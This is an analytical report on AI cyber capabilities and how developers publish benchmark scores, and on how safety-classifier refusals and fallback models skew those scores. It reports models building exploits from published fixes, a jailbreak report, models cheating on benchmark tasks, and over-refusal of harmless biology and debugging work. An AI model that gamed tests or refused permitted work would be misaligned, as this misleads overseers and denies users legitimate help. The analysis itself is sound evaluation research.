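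Developers have a reason to withhold details of a flaw until users have had time to install the fix, which can be much later than the day the maintainer finishes it. In some of Anthropic's tests, Mythos Preview produced a working exploit on its own from only the public identifier of a known flaw and a reference to a change in the program's code. One exploit for the Linux kernel took under a day and cost under $2,000. An attacker with a similar model could work backwards from a published fix before most people had installed it.

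An overall score could still encourage misuse of a public model with strong safeguards, because a high score would show attackers that a jailbreak is worth the effort. But OpenAI publicly said that Astra had reached its Critical level, which gives attackers the same information, so a percentage on a standard test probably adds little danger. A success rate against a named product with unrepaired flaws is riskier because it identifies a target.

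### Rivals and test questions

Anthropic screens requests to Fable 5 for attempts at distillation, which means training another model on its outputs. A rival would need large numbers of outputs to do this, so the concern is a reason to control users' access. It isn't a reason to withhold benchmark scores, because they give a rival nothing to train on.

Rivals can learn from published results that a goal is achievable. In 2019 OpenAI acknowledged that some researchers could reproduce GPT-2, and hoped that its release strategy would limit how many did so at first. That reasoning supports withholding the training method more than the scores. Developers now routinely announce record scores, so they evidently don't consider the help to rivals a serious drawback. Carlini and colleagues may have given rivals something more useful than a score when they explained that Mythos Preview's hacking skills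 had emerged from general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently, without training specifically for hacking.

Exposing test questions creates a different problem, because later models may see the answers during training. Carlini and colleagues found it hard to tell whether a model that reproduces a known flaw has worked it out or memorized it. Mythos Preview had also nearly reached the maximum score on their existing tests, so they switched to searching for undiscovered flaws. ARC Prize was also concerned that exposed questions could end up in training data, so it refused to show its private questions to Fable 5.

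Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* calls Astra's use of a remembered flaw on ExploitBench "weaker evidence of solving an unfamiliar problem". On OpenAI's replacement test, Astra found two previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI is disclosing to the maintainers. A developer may therefore have good reason to keep test material private, both to prevent models from memorizing it and to avoid exposing flaws before maintainers can fix them. It can still publish the score and describe how it ran the test.

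### Unfinished models, cost and legal risk

Neither Anthropic's announcement of Project Glasswing nor OpenAI's August post on Astra cites model instability, testing costs or legal risk as a reason for secrecy, but all three are plausible motives.

Early results can mislead. Epoch AI, a research organisation, found in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) that people comparing Mythos Preview with GPT-5.5 had been using scores from two different versions of Mythos Preview without realising it. An early version was very close to GPT-5.5 on cybersecurity, but the one that Glasswing partners received in April was much stronger. Some people who called the model overhyped had been right about the version they had scores for.

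This is a good reason to delay a full set of scores and to say exactly which version a result describes, but it doesn't justify saying nothing. OpenAI announced its preliminary finding on Astra while the model was still in development. A developer can often reach a conclusion like that before the exact scores stop changing.

Testing can be expensive, though published figures vary widely. Anthropic spent under $20,000 on a thousand runs searching OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, citing TechCrunch, put the cost of OpenAI's search for Linux flaws at $1.2 million. Tests with expert staff also take up their time. The expense and staff time can explain why a developer never ran a test, but publishing the score from a completed test costs very little.

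Developers have some grounds to fear legal consequences. In June, the report of a jailbreak led to the export-control order on Fable 5. A finding can also trigger a company's own rules. OpenAI, for example, paused internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet its stricter security requirements. But results are supposed to have such consequences, because regulators and safety teams need them to decide what to do. A company might reasonably tell a regulator before the public to give the regulator time to respond. Fear of regulation alone is a poor reason to withhold a score, because the public has the most reason to see the results that are most likely to bring regulation.

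### Do developers publish what sells?

Critics have long accused developers of playing up their models' dangers for publicity. In 2019 EFF, an American digital-rights group, wrote that OpenAI's release strategy for GPT-2 "could have been much better" and objected to unsupported hints about dangers. Oren Etzioni then led the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which had released its own language model, Grover, in stages. He praised OpenAI's gradual release but told MIT Technology Review that he questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted".

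Mythos Preview drew the same criticism. Pluralsight's *What is Claude Mythos?* lists the security researcher Bruce Schneier among the experts who questioned whether Anthropic's concern was a sales pitch. Anthropic did plan to charge for using the model. According to its *Project Glasswing* (2026), participants would pay $25 per million input tokens (small pieces of text) and $125 per million output tokens once their free credits ran out.

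Developers' warnings about their models still appear alongside advertising. On its product page for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic shows benchmark scores and explains that such models could help people create cyberattacks or dangerous weapons. OpenAI called GPT-6 Cyber "a major step up from GPT-5.6 Cyber" in its announcement, as quoted in The Vanguard USA.

Developers reply that their warnings are sincere and that they publish to inform people. The hashes are some evidence for this, since Anthropic will look bad if the documents turn out to be empty or trivial. Developers also publish some unfavorable results. Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* describes developers' benchmark tables as "marketing collateral first and comparison tools second", but notes that in OpenAI's own numbers, Anthropic's Fable 5.1 beat Astra on three tests.

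The best outside check of Anthropic's claims about Mythos partly supports them. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model builds exploits. It estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. Epoch relied on published scores, including some from the developers, so the estimate isn't fully independent.

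Epoch was less sure that Mythos Preview was much better than earlier models at finding flaws. Among 21 notable organisations, the number of recorded high-severity and critical flaws was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing included up to $100 million in free usage, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. In curl, a widely used and heavily checked piece of software, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model worked better than earlier tools.

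The published claims had substance, but outsiders needed months of additional evidence to tell which ones were strong. Selective publication does the most harm through the results it leaves out. When a developer omits a test that it reported for its last model, readers can't tell whether the result was poor, dangerous or never produced. A developer that advertises one exploit-building score also has little basis for claiming that a similar score would be unsafe to publish.

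### What defenders and researchers need to know

Secrecy also makes it harder for other people to prepare. A hospital that installs software updates once a month needs to know whether a model can turn a published fix into an attack within a day, but it doesn't need the code for the attack. Carlini and colleagues urge organisations to install updates faster and to start using models that are already public to search for flaws. Such advice is only convincing if readers can see how capable the new models are, which is a strong argument for publishing overall scores.

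OpenAI and Anthropic largely accept that defenders need warning, and they respond mainly by giving some of them early access. Anthropic provided Mythos Preview to eleven launch partners and more than 40 other organisations, and promised to report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned. On 6 October 2026, it expanded its Cyber Verification Program to three levels of access for security professionals. OpenAI is backing a $1 billion programme to subsidise access for government agencies and essential services with limited resources.

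According to TechCrunch, as relayed by The Vanguard USA, some security researchers complain that the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers, who can download open-weight models and remove the safeguards. Publishing more scores wouldn't solve that problem, because these researchers want to use the model.

A company that gives independent researchers access to a model can also take that access away. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed that a neutral board decide who gets early access during a staged release. Researchers would then have less reason to fear losing access if they published unflattering results. In Glasswing and Daybreak, the developers still approve the participants.

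### Similar abilities in open models

Restricting a model achieves less if anyone can soon download another with the same abilities. According to Epoch AI, the startup AISLE claims that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic presented as discoveries by Mythos Preview. Those models may still be unable to replace Mythos Preview, because recognising a flaw is probably easier than finding it in a large program, and Epoch found that Mythos Preview's clearest advantage was in building exploits.

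OpenAI and Anthropic expect other developers to catch up, and both treat this as a reason to act quickly. OpenAI wrote in its cybersecurity action plan that these abilities are "unlikely to remain concentrated" in a few leading American companies for long, and Anthropic made the same prediction when it launched Glasswing. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argued that the company's restrictions had given defenders "a window of time" to repair flaws before similar models became widely available.

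That reply is reasonable as a case for restricting access, provided that maintainers can repair the flaws fast enough. It justifies withholding details only for a limited time, because secrecy protects very little once maintainers have issued a fix and people have had time to install it, or once a downloadable model can find the same flaw. It does not justify withholding an overall score during the window, when defenders most need to know how much time they have.

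## What happens to benchmark scores when a model refuses?

When a model refuses a benchmark task, testers can count the refusal as a failure, let a fallback model answer instead, or leave the task out of the score. Each choice is defensible, but they can produce very different results. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions that most non-experts get wrong, Claude Fable 5 ranked second when a fallback model answered the questions it refused and 94th when those questions counted as failures.

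The choice hardly matters on benchmarks where Fable 5's classifiers rarely fire. SWE-bench Pro, for example, tests whether a model can fix problems in real software projects. Anthropic reported scores of 80% for Fable 5 and 80.3% for Mythos 5, which lacks those classifiers. The choice matters mostly in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity.

### How testers scored Fable 5 in June 2026

Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that benchmarks AI models, tested Fable 5 before its launch and had Claude Opus 4.8 answer the requests the classifiers blocked. Together the two models scored 64.9 on the company's Intelligence Index, which combines ten benchmarks. That put Fable 5 first, about 5 points ahead of GPT-5.5, the best model from another developer. Opus 4.8 took over on about 8% of tasks, mostly science questions. Anthropic had reported a rate of under 5%, but that was for customer sessions,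 which probably include fewer graduate-level science questions than benchmarks do.

Vals AI, another testing company, did the same. According to its *Claude Fable 5* (2026), the API refused so many biology and cybersecurity questions that the company used Opus 4.8 as a fallback. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Vals AI also published a second set of scores, which counted every refusal as a failure. The Vals Index, which averages scores over many subjects, barely moved, from 75.14% to 74.92%, but the GPQA Diamond score fell from 93.18% to 55.56%.

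Other testers took different approaches. Agents' Last Exam, a set of long professional tasks, separated the tasks Fable 5 finished alone from those Opus 4.8 worked on. Tessl, which sells tools for coding agents, left the refused tasks out of its comparison. ARC Prize ran no verified tests because of Anthropic's data-retention terms.

### The arithmetic of refusals

Let *r* be the share of tasks that the model refuses, *a* its accuracy on the tasks it answers, and *b* the fallback model's accuracy on the refused tasks. The score is then:

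- (1 − *r*) × *a* if refusals count as failures
- (1 − *r*) × *a* + *r* × *b* if a fallback model answers the refused tasks
- *a* if testers drop the refused tasks

In the earlier chemistry example, a filter blocked 60 of 100 problems and the model scored 36%. That score rises to 90% if testers drop the blocked problems. If a fallback model solves 42 of them, the combined score is 78%.

These scores only set limits on what the model would have achieved without refusals. Its score would have been (1 − *r*) × *a* if it had failed every refused task, and (1 − *r*) × *a* + *r* if it had solved them all. In the chemistry example, the limits are 36% and 96%. The gap between them always equals *r*, so the more a model refuses, the less precisely the benchmark measures its underlying capability.

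Readers can narrow the range if they assume the model would do at least as well on the refused tasks as its fallback did. The lower limit then rises to the fallback score. This assumption is reasonable for Fable 5 because Mythos 5 beat Opus 4.8 on every test in Anthropic's summary table that both models took. But a model that is better on average can still do worse on a particular group of tasks.

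Readers can use Vals AI's two scores for GPQA Diamond to estimate the share of questions that Fable 5 refused. The scores differ by 37.6 percentage points, and all of that difference comes from questions that Fable 5 refused and Opus 4.8 answered correctly. Fable 5 must therefore have refused at least 37.6% of the questions. It can't have refused more than 44.4%, because it answered 55.6% correctly. Fable 5 was therefore right on at least 89% of the questions it answered. The filter caused its fall to 94th place, so readers can learn almost nothing from that ranking about its knowledge of science.

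The fallback score has the opposite problem, since it can hide how often another model answered. Anthropic measured Mythos 5 at 94.1% on GPQA Diamond, less than one point above Vals AI's fallback score for Fable 5. Someone who saw only those two scores could not tell that Opus 4.8 had answered more than a third of the questions for Fable 5, because Opus 4.8 also does very well on this test. Anthropic considers the test too easy for its current models and plans to stop reporting it.

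The fallback model contributes less on harder tests. In Artificial Analysis's tests, Fable 5 scored 53% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, with the fallback model, Opus 4.8, answering 9% of the questions. Opus 4.8 scored about 46% on the whole exam by itself. If it did equally well on the questions it answered for Fable 5, it supplied about 4 of Fable 5's 53 points. Counting refusals as failures would then shrink Fable 5's lead over Opus 4.8 from about 7 points to about 3.

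### A worked example with Fable 5.1

Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives enough detail to apply every rule to two benchmarks, SRE Bench and Terminal-Bench 2.1. Vals AI again used fallback models, Claude Opus 5 and Opus 4.8, and also reported scores that count every fallback-assisted task as a failure. The numbers of solved tasks in the table are calculated from Vals AI's percentages.

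| | SRE Bench | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Total results | 262 | 267 |
| Fable 5.1 worked alone | 67, of which 28 correct | 244, of which 211 correct |
| A fallback model took part | 195, of which 32 correct | 23, of which 16 correct |
| Score if refusals count as failures | 10.7% | 79.0% |
| Score with fallback | 22.9% | 85.0% |
| Score if testers drop refused tasks | 41.8% | 86.5% |
| Possible score without refusals | 10.7% to 85.1% | 79.0% to 87.6% |

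On Terminal-Bench, the refusals cause little uncertainty. Fable 5.1 scores between 79% and 87% whichever scoring rule a tester chooses, and it could not have scored above 88% even by solving every blocked task. Assuming it would have matched its fallback models on those tasks, the range narrows to 85.0–87.6%.

On SRE Bench, the classifiers intervened in 74% of tasks, and the result is nearly useless as a measure of underlying capability because the data fit any score from 10.7% to 85.1%. Assuming that Fable 5.1 would have matched its fallbacks raises the lower limit only to 22.9%. The score on the 67 unblocked tasks was 41.8%, which is correct for the whole benchmark only if Fable 5.1 would have solved the blocked tasks at the same rate. With so few tasks, chance alone could easily move that figure by 6 points in either direction.

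Vals AI found smaller effects in subjects that seem unrelated to the filters. Counting fallback-assisted tasks as failures lowered Fable 5.1's score from 55.29% to 54.33% on Legal Research Bench and from 6.67% to 5.83% on a legal benchmark from the company Harvey. The second drop, though less than one point, removes an eighth of the model's successes on that benchmark.

### What the calculation assumes

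The calculation treats each result as a single pass or fail with equal weight. Terminal-Bench 2.1 has 89 tasks, so Vals AI's 267 results probably come from three attempts at each. The percentages are still correct for attempts, but the 23 attempts that involved a fallback could come from as few as 8 tasks, so they may not be 23 independent pieces of evidence.

Counting refusals as failures also gives Fable 5.1 no credit for work it did before a fallback model took over. This can matter a lot for long tasks, though it matters little for multiple-choice questions. LatchBio, a company that makes software for biologists, tested Fable 5.1 on its own benchmarks and found that most refusals outside biosecurity came after the model had begun its analysis. In the median run of this kind, the model had produced about 1,900 tokens of output and run four commands before the refusal. When a fallback model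 finishes such a task, both models have contributed to the success, so *b* no longer measures what the fallback model could do alone.

Switching models partway through a task may also make it harder to finish. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, Anthropic measured Mythos 5 at 88.0%, Opus 4.8 at 82.7% and Fable 5 with fallback at 84.3%. Fable 5 refused in 20.9% of attempts, and Opus 4.8 took over. If Fable 5 matched Mythos 5 on the other attempts, its score on the interrupted ones must have been about 18 points lower than Mythos 5's. That is more than three times the 5.3-point gap between Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 on the whole benchmark.

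The gap may have arisen because the classifiers blocked the tasks on which Mythos 5 has the largest advantage, or because Opus 4.8 does worse when it takes over half-finished work. Some of the gap could also be chance, since 20.9% of Anthropic's 445 attempts is only 93.

The limits also hold only if the unblocked answers are the model's best. In Tessl's comparison, *Claude Fable 5 vs Opus 4.8*, Fortuin and Fernandez (2026) note that Fable 5's hidden safeguard was still active during their run, so it may have weakened some of the answers they scored.

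Even when all these assumptions hold, the limits apply only to one way of running the test. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported 91.4% for Fable 5.1 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, also with fallback. That is higher than the 87.6% it would have scored in Vals AI's test if it had solved every blocked task. Refusals can't explain this difference, so it must have another cause, such as the harness, the time limits or chance.

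Timeouts lower scores much as refusals do, so a low score on a security benchmark doesn't prove that safeguards interfered. Compagna (2026) tested Fable 5 for Endor Labs, a software security company, on 200 tasks that involved fixing software vulnerabilities. The model produced working code in 59.8% of tasks but passed the security tests in only 19.0%. Compagna also recorded more timeouts than for any earlier model.

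### Two doubtful reports

The formulas also help to check claims about refusals. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks in Agents' Last Exam, and that the pass rate was 22.8% on the tasks Fable 5 did alone, 17.6% on those that went to Opus 4.8, and 22.0% overall. These figures are inconsistent, because if 35% of the tasks had gone to Opus 4.8, the overall rate would have been 21.0%. An overall rate of 22.0% requires a share of about 15%, or between 13% and 17% allowing for rounding.

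The 35% could still be right if it came from a different run or a different set of tasks. The exam's newer leaderboard can't be used to check this, because Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* covers a revised set of 122 tasks and has no result for Fable 5. Until the testers' own counts are available, 15% is the only figure consistent with the published pass rates.

The other claim comes from Machine Heart's *How Fable 5 Refused All 200 Questions Yet Still Ranked First*, which says that Fable 5 refused every task in ProgramBench and scored zero, but still topped the leaderboard. In each task, the model gets a compiled program and its documentation and must write source code that behaves the same way.

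Fable 5's reported refusals on ProgramBench are credible. Anthropic published no ProgramBench score for the model because its cyber classifiers block this kind of work, and a chart in *Claude's Benchmark Problems* shows a fallback rate of 100%. The model's first-place ranking is much harder to believe. If refusals count as failures, a model that refuses every task scores zero and can rank first only if every other model also scores zero. If a fallback model answers every task instead, the score measures only the fallback model's performance.

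In Anthropic's own evaluation, the substitute, Opus 4.8, passed 79–88% of the hidden tests, depending on how long it worked, while Mythos 5 passed 84–93%. Anthropic left out 34 of the 200 tasks because their tests were unreliable. If Fable 5 did appear at the top of a ProgramBench leaderboard, the score would have been Opus 4.8's.

### Why dropping refused tasks biases comparisons

When testers drop refused tasks, they score a model only on the work it attempted. This can distort the score because a filter doesn't choose tasks at random. Suppose two models each solve 90% of 50 easy tasks and 30% of 50 hard ones, which gives both a true score of 60%. If one model has a filter that blocks the hard tasks, and testers drop them from its score, that model scores 90% while the other scores 60%.

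The bias can also go the other way if a filter mostly blocks easy tasks. Testers usually can't tell which has happened from the refusals alone. On SRE Bench, Fable 5.1 solved 42% of the tasks it did alone, while the fallback models solved 16% of the blocked ones. The blocked tasks may have been harder, or the fallback models may have been weaker. Vals AI could find out by running Opus 5 on all 262 tasks and comparing its scores on the blocked and unblocked tasks.

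Agents' Last Exam shows no sign that its blocked tasks were unusually hard. Opus 4.8 passed 15.8% of tasks when it worked alone and 17.6% of the tasks it took over from Fable 5, although Fable 5 may have helped by starting some of them.

Across LatchBio's 10,552 runs, Fable 5.1 almost always refused tasks about pathogens, such as how a virus escapes the immune system. It often refused to interpret human genomes too, but never refused tasks about zebrafish or mice. On TxBench-PP, a benchmark from the company's therapeutics work, it answered only 7 of 100 tasks, so its score without refusals could have been anywhere within a 93-point range. LatchBio concluded that small samples and differences in difficulty made it very hard to compare Fable 5.1 with Opus 5 numerically, and described individual improvements instead.

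One partial remedy is to score every model on the same tasks. Snorkel AI (2026) did this on Senior SWE-bench, a test of advanced software engineering, to deal with cheating rather than refusals. It found that some models had cheated on 12 of the 100 tasks and removed those tasks from the default ranking for all models, so no model was ranked on an easier set than its rivals.

Fortuin and Fernandez gave Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 practical tasks along with a "skill", a published set of instructions for that type of work. On the 917 tasks that both models completed, Fable 5 scored 92.9 out of 100 and Opus 4.8 scored 92.0. These scores exclude another 26 tasks that Opus 4.8 completed but Fable 5 refused.

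Both scores cover the same tasks, so the comparison is fair for those tasks. But the 26 excluded tasks, under 3% of the total, are enough to change which model comes first. If each refusal counts as zero, Fable 5's average falls to 90.3. Opus 4.8 would then win if it averaged more than about 32 on the excluded tasks, which is very likely given its average of 92.0 on the others. If Opus 4.8 instead answered the tasks Fable 5 refused, Fable 5 would keep its 0.9-point lead, because both models would get the same marks on those 26 tasks.

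The exclusions also matter because they affect some users more than others. The excluded tasks included four defensive security reviews, five routine bioinformatics tasks and a survey of research on AI in drug discovery. The score of 92.9 is therefore a reasonable guide for a web developer but not for a biologist. Fable 5 scored 95.0 on 51 authentication and security scenarios, compared with 96.6 for Opus 4.8. That result covers only the security work the classifiers allowed, and a developer who asked Fable 5 to check a web application for vulnerabilities might have got no answer.

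### Why scores change when the model doesn't

Developers can adjust a classifier at any time without retraining the model. This changes the share of refused tasks and every score that counts refusals. It can also change the accuracy on answered tasks, because a stricter classifier leaves a different set of tasks to answer.

Mercor, a company that tests AI on professional work, tested Claude Fable 5 before and after the model got a stricter cybersecurity classifier. In June, Fable 5 easily came first on Mercor's software engineering benchmark, according to the company's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026). In July, after returning from its suspension with the stricter classifier, it scored 54.8%, about 10 points lower, according to Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed*. It still came first, but its lead over Opus 4.8 was now 9.5 points.

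Almost all of the loss was in one half of the benchmark, the Observability tasks, in which a model has to find faults using logs and other records from a running system. Fable 5's score fell from 69.67% to 50.33% on these tasks, but only from 61.33% to 59.33% on Integration tasks. It did about the same as before on Mercor's test of legal, banking and consulting work, solving 243 of 480 tasks compared with 246 in June.

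The classifier may have passed more of these tasks to Opus 4.8 because looking for faults in a system resembles looking for weaknesses to exploit. This is more likely than Mercor's suggestion that the new release struggled with diagnosis. Anthropic had warned that the new filter would flag more harmless debugging, and a weaker ability to diagnose faults wouldn't explain why the change came with that filter. A count of fallbacks for each task would show which explanation is right. If the classifier is responsible, it probably diverted well over 19% of the Observability tasks, because Opus 4.8 would have solved some of the tasks it received.

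Loosening a filter can raise scores just as quickly, even if the model itself hasn't improved. The biology filter change that Anthropic announced in August cut related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests. If the change had the same effect on all of Fable 5's refusals in GPQA Diamond, and the model did as well on the newly unblocked questions as on those it already answered, its score with refusals counted as failures would rise from 55.6% to between 84% and 93%.

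That estimate may be too optimistic for specialised tests. When LatchBio tested Fable 5.1 several weeks after Anthropic's announcement, the model still refused nearly everything on some of LatchBio's benchmarks. An 85% reduction across a developer's own sample of requests is a poor guide to results on a benchmark made up of the requests the developer most wants to block.

The harness also affects refusals. On SpatialBench-Verified, one of LatchBio's biology tests, Fable 5.1 refused 49.3% of tasks with a harness named Pi and 16.8% of the same tasks with Anthropic's Claude Code. Opus 5 refused more often with Claude Code than with Pi on every benchmark outside biosecurity, so testers can't assume that the harness that reduces refusals for one model will do so for others.

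Some harnesses also retry refused requests. The documentation for UK AISI's testing tool, Inspect, describes one built-in agent that makes three more attempts by default after a refusal, and another that makes none. If a classifier's decision varies between attempts, the first agent will record fewer refusals.

A better fallback model can also raise a score. Vals AI used Opus 4.8 as its fallback in June, but in September it also used the newer Opus 5, so any improvement from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 in its fallback scores could come partly from the fallback model. *Agents on Rails* (Kryukov and Petrov, 2026) reported that Fable 5.1 solved 58 of 63 runs on tasks using Rails, a tool for building websites, and that it "does security work now". The security result may reflect a looser filter or a change in the model, but a fallback model could create the same impression if the testers didn't check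 which model had answered.

Testers also revise their benchmarks. Artificial Analysis gave Fable 5 a score of 64.9 in June but listed it at 62 in September, when Fable 5.1 scored 66. The company had replaced some of the tests in its index in the meantime, so the two scores for Fable 5 aren't comparable, and the lower one isn't evidence that the classifiers reduced its performance.

The company's fallback rates aren't comparable either. It reported that Opus 4.8 took over on about 8% of tasks in June, and that fallback models produced about 4% of the output tokens in September. A short science question and an hour-long programming task each count as one task, but the programming task produces far more tokens. So the share of blocked tasks may have fallen, stayed the same or risen.

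### Which rule answers which question

The right rule depends on what the reader wants to know.

| Question | Score to use |
|---|---|
| What will I get if my software passes refused requests to another model? | The fallback score, with the same fallback model |
| What will I get if it doesn't? | The score with refusals counted as failures |
| How good is the model at the work it accepts? | The score without refused tasks, with every model scored on the same tasks |
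| How good could the model be without refusals? | The full range of possible scores |

The first two scores measure available capability and are the most useful for buyers. A company that uses Fable 5.1 with Opus 5 as a backup should look at the fallback score, since its staff will get answers from both models. A laboratory whose software stops at a refusal should count refusals as failures. Both should prefer tests that resemble their own work, because a model's average refusal rate may differ greatly from the rate in their field.

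The fallback score is a poor basis for judging progress in AI. If a developer makes a model much better at biology but blocks most biology questions, the score will mainly reflect the older model that answers the blocked questions. Counting refusals as failures is even worse, because a more capable model with a stricter filter can score lower than its predecessor. A government that wants to know how dangerous the underlying model is should look at the upper end of the range and treat a wide range as a reason to ask for tests without safeguards.

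If testers publish the total number of tasks, the number in which a fallback model took part, and the number solved with and without its help, readers can calculate every score in this section, so testers don't have to choose a single scoring rule in advance. Vals AI's September results come close to providing these counts for two benchmarks. Artificial Analysis published a blended score with only an approximate fallback rate, so readers have to guess how many points came from the fallback model.

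Collecting these numbers takes little extra work. Inspect records how many requests a fallback model answered in each task and lets testers filter the results accordingly. But when a fallback model answers, Anthropic's API doesn't report which category of safeguard blocked the original request, so a tester who also wants to know why the first model refused has to run the benchmark again without fallback.

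## What does a refusal reveal about ability?

A refusal alone is poor evidence of how well a model can do a task. Some people conclude that the model can't do it, and testers treat it the same way if they count refusals as failures on a benchmark. Others conclude that the model must be dangerously good at the task, because otherwise its developer wouldn't have bothered to block it. Either may be true of a particular model.

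### Refusing a task and being unable to do it

A refusal shows that a model can't do a task only if a model that could do it would have answered. This isn't true of refusal-heavy models, because developers add safeguards to stop them from answering even when they can.

OpenAI tested its own models on RemoteExploitBench, which tests whether a model can break into business software over a network. Business Today's *An AI model that can hack?* lists GitLab, PostgreSQL and Jenkins among the targets. According to ETV Bharat, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Cyber completed 95% of the tasks, while GPT-6 Astra refused every one. Astra was running under Daybreak Blue, without OpenAI's cybersecurity filters, so the refusals probably came from the model's own training. Counting them as failures would give Astra a score of zero, even though GPT-6 Cyber is a version of Astra.

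The comparison doesn't prove that Astra could have scored 95%. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Cyber further training in finding flaws, testing how attackers could exploit them and helping to fix them, so the models differ in skill as well as in how readily they refuse. OpenAI claims that GPT-6 Cyber does better on most cybersecurity tasks "even when Astra does not refuse the request", as quoted in The Vanguard USA. To isolate the effect of refusals, OpenAI would have to test one model with and without them. This is easy if the refusals come from a separate filter that a developer can switch off, but harder if the model has learned to refuse, because removing learned refusals usually means changing the model.

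The tests that Astra did attempt roughly indicate how much the extra training added. In web penetration testing, Astra found about four-fifths as many flaws as GPT-6 Cyber. The two were slightly closer on ExploitGym, although OpenAI may not have used the same version of the test for both. If Astra had also done about four-fifths as well as GPT-6 Cyber on RemoteExploitBench, it would have scored roughly 75%. The ratio could be very different for another kind of task, but 75% is still a better estimate than zero.

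Other tests support this conclusion. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* confirms that the model solved more than a third of the company's challenges, which use real systems. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that Astra, with its safeguards disabled, took over a hardened simulated company network in every run that UK AISI completed, although no security staff were defending the network. OpenAI rates both Astra and GPT-6 Cyber as Critical in cybersecurity, so it doesn't take Astra's refusals as a sign of weakness.

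A model can refuse a kind of work in one test and excel at it in another, so judging it by its refusals alone can lead outsiders to badly underestimate it. With Daybreak Blue access, GPT-5.6 Sol attempted only 2% of OpenAI's advanced cybersecurity requests, yet it beat the company's specialised models on the standard version of ExploitBench. OpenAI describes ExploitBench as harder than ExploitGym because more of the target's defences stay on and the model gets less information about the flaw. The wording or setting of the requests probably explains why Sol attempted one set and not the other.

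### Refusing a task and being dangerously good at it

A refusal doesn't by itself show that a model could do something dangerous well, because safeguard classifiers mostly respond to the subject of a conversation. They don't test whether the model's help would be any good. A filter for questions about viruses will block them whether the model would answer them well or badly.

LatchBio's tests of Claude Fable 5.1 show how much ordinary biology such a filter can block. The model refused all of the company's long-horizon tasks and nearly all the tasks on its biosecurity and therapeutics benchmarks. Besides refusing work on pathogens, it refused to assess how genetic variants affect people's responses to drugs, which LatchBio considered less clearly risky.

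The model seldom refused to write scripts that correct for differences between batches of samples, or to choose a statistical test for gene activity. It would also count the genetic differences between a sample and a reference genome. It would work on mouse data but not on many human genomes, which makes sense if the safeguards respond to the subject. This pattern is unlikely to reflect the model's abilities, because a model that can analyse mouse data well can probably do much the same with human data.

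Most refusals on the biosecurity benchmarks came almost instantly, which suggested to LatchBio that a classifier had blocked the request itself. On the other benchmarks, most came partway through the work. In 40% of these late refusals, the model had already opened an .h5ad file, which stores data on gene activity in single cells. Something in the data or in the model's own work may therefore have triggered the block after the original request had passed.

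A late refusal shows that the model could begin the task, but not that it would have reached the right answer or that the answer would have helped an attacker.

The tasks Fable 5.1 finished are better evidence of its ability. In one, several software tools disagreed about which stretches of DNA were missing from a genome. Fable 5.1 counted only the deletions that at least two tools had found, while Claude Opus 5 counted every deletion any tool reported, so its total was far too high. In another, the data came from the same subjects at different times. Fable 5.1 allowed for this, but Opus 5 treated the samples as independent and got the wrong answer. These examples suggest that Fable 5.1 would also do well on some of the genome tasks it refused. But LatchBio picked them to illustrate improvements, so they don't show how often the model is right.

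The same model can also refuse the same tasks at very different rates. On one of LatchBio's benchmarks, Fable 5.1 refused about three times as often with the Pi harness as with Claude Code, although the danger of the tasks and the model's knowledge of biology were the same.

Safeguards can block work that much weaker models do freely. For example, they can block the exploit demonstration that led to Fable 5's suspension, which Anthropic reproduced with Claude Haiku 4.5. Bowen and colleagues found that o1 and GPT-4o knew about the same amount of chemistry, but o1 refused dangerous requests far more often. Anyone who treated refusals as a sign of dangerous knowledge would have wrongly ranked o1 far above GPT-4o.

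### What a filter reveals about its developer's beliefs

Developers know more about their models than outsiders do, and their choice of what to block is some evidence of what they privately think the models can do. Blocking harmless requests annoys paying customers, so a developer with no concerns about biology would have little reason to block harmless biology questions.

But developers also block subjects when they are unsure whether a model has a dangerous ability. Anthropic widened its biology filter for Fable 5 as a precaution, even though it judged the underlying model below its threshold for novel weapons. A user who gets a refusal can't tell whether the developer has found a dangerous ability or merely failed to rule one out.

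Developers also change filters without changing the model. When Anthropic loosened Fable 5's biology filter in August 2026, anyone who took refusals as a sign of ability would have wrongly concluded that the model had become less capable.

Some blocks depend on how much a developer trusts the user, or on its commercial interests. OpenAI planned to let selected testers use Astra for security work that it blocks for the public. Axios describes AI companies as trying to equip defenders without accidentally giving malicious hackers the same abilities, and companies with equally capable models can strike that balance differently. Anthropic's filter against distillation is meant to stop rivals from copying its model, so a block from that filter is very little evidence that the requested answer was dangerous.

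A developer's explicit finding about a model's abilities is much better evidence than its filters, because a refusal alone gives readers nothing to check. When OpenAI states that Astra has reached its Critical level, readers can compare that claim with the tests that OpenAI and outside groups ran.

### Refusals and admissions of ignorance

Sometimes a model declines because it doesn't know the answer. A good model will admit that it can't find a phone number for a person who doesn't exist. It may also decline to give out a real person's private number, to protect that person's privacy. The two replies can look almost identical, but only the first is evidence that the model lacks the information.

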